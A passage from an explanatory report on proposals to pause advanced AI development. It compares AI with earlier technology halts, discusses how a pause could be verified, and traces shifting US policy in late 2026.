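Lifland supports the power to block models, although he expects bitter disputes about when a risk is unacceptable. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, but he thinks the necessary slowdown would last far longer than the American lead over China. A law in one country, like a merger there, does not bind anyone abroad.

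### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The comparison below covers four conditions that affected how easily earlier halts came about.

| Technology | Who else could develop it | Commercial value | Could outsiders check a halt? | If nobody decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Many states | None | Hardly at all | A small programme continued |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–1992 | A handful of states | None | Yes, except for very small explosions | Testing continued |
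| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Britain and France together, and the Soviet Union | Doubtful | Yes | Public money ran out |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Large, but still in the future | Partly, through publications | Research continued |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | Several American and Chinese companies | Very large already | Only with access to the company | Development continues |

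The most obvious difference is commercial value. No leader in the earlier cases had to give up income on the scale that AI companies now earn. The American biological weapons programme, for example, earned nothing. Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Liu. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter but made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so it depends on investors who expect rapid growth. Liu reports that some of them were already disappointed when OpenAI paused its training in August.

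A pause is easier to achieve because only a few companies can train the most advanced models. In this respect, AI is more like nuclear testing than biological weapons. That number may grow as training methods become more efficient and chips improve. *Pause For Thought* warns that people might eventually be able to train a powerful model on a laptop, and a pause that depended on a few companies would then fail however much authority their leaders had.

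It is currently hard to verify that a pause is real. One reader of Amodei's announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would now use its computers for the next stage of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Reagan's officials had the same suspicion about the Soviet test halt in 1985. In August, some people wondered whether OpenAI was citing safety to excuse a training run that had gone badly.

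Evaluators working inside AI companies could verify a pause in development, as the American seismologists in Kazakhstan did for nuclear testing. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. Outsiders could not have measured this from published models alone. But evaluators can verify a pause only in companies that admit them, so a mutual halt with China would require Chinese companies to admit them too.

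Congress stopped the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it, but private investors pay for most AI development, so it continues unless somebody intervenes. Amodei's proposed waiting period would reverse that default for one kind of work, because companies would have to wait before using each new model for AI research, even if no official ordered them to. His proposal to let the government block dangerous models would still require officials to act.

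### Trump's changing position

States have led AI regulation in the United States so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). National policy therefore depends heavily on what the president wants, and President Trump's statements changed repeatedly in the autumn of 2026.

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety measures, and in early October he announced a government task force on AI. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

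Trump had the same legal powers throughout these ten weeks. A campaigner for a pause who relied on the president's authority would have had good reason for hope in early November and much less by the end of the month. Companies and foreign governments face the same uncertainty, and a rival is unlikely to give up much in return for a policy that might change in two weeks.

The administration has continued some of the work begun under the September accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 without either having to give up a weapon. The AI pause that Sanders wants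 Trump to negotiate with Xi would require far more from both leaders.

Congress may become more important. Its balance of power will shift in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development. Trump could veto such a bill, but its supporters could attach it to a spending bill he needed, as supporters of the nuclear testing moratorium did in 1992.
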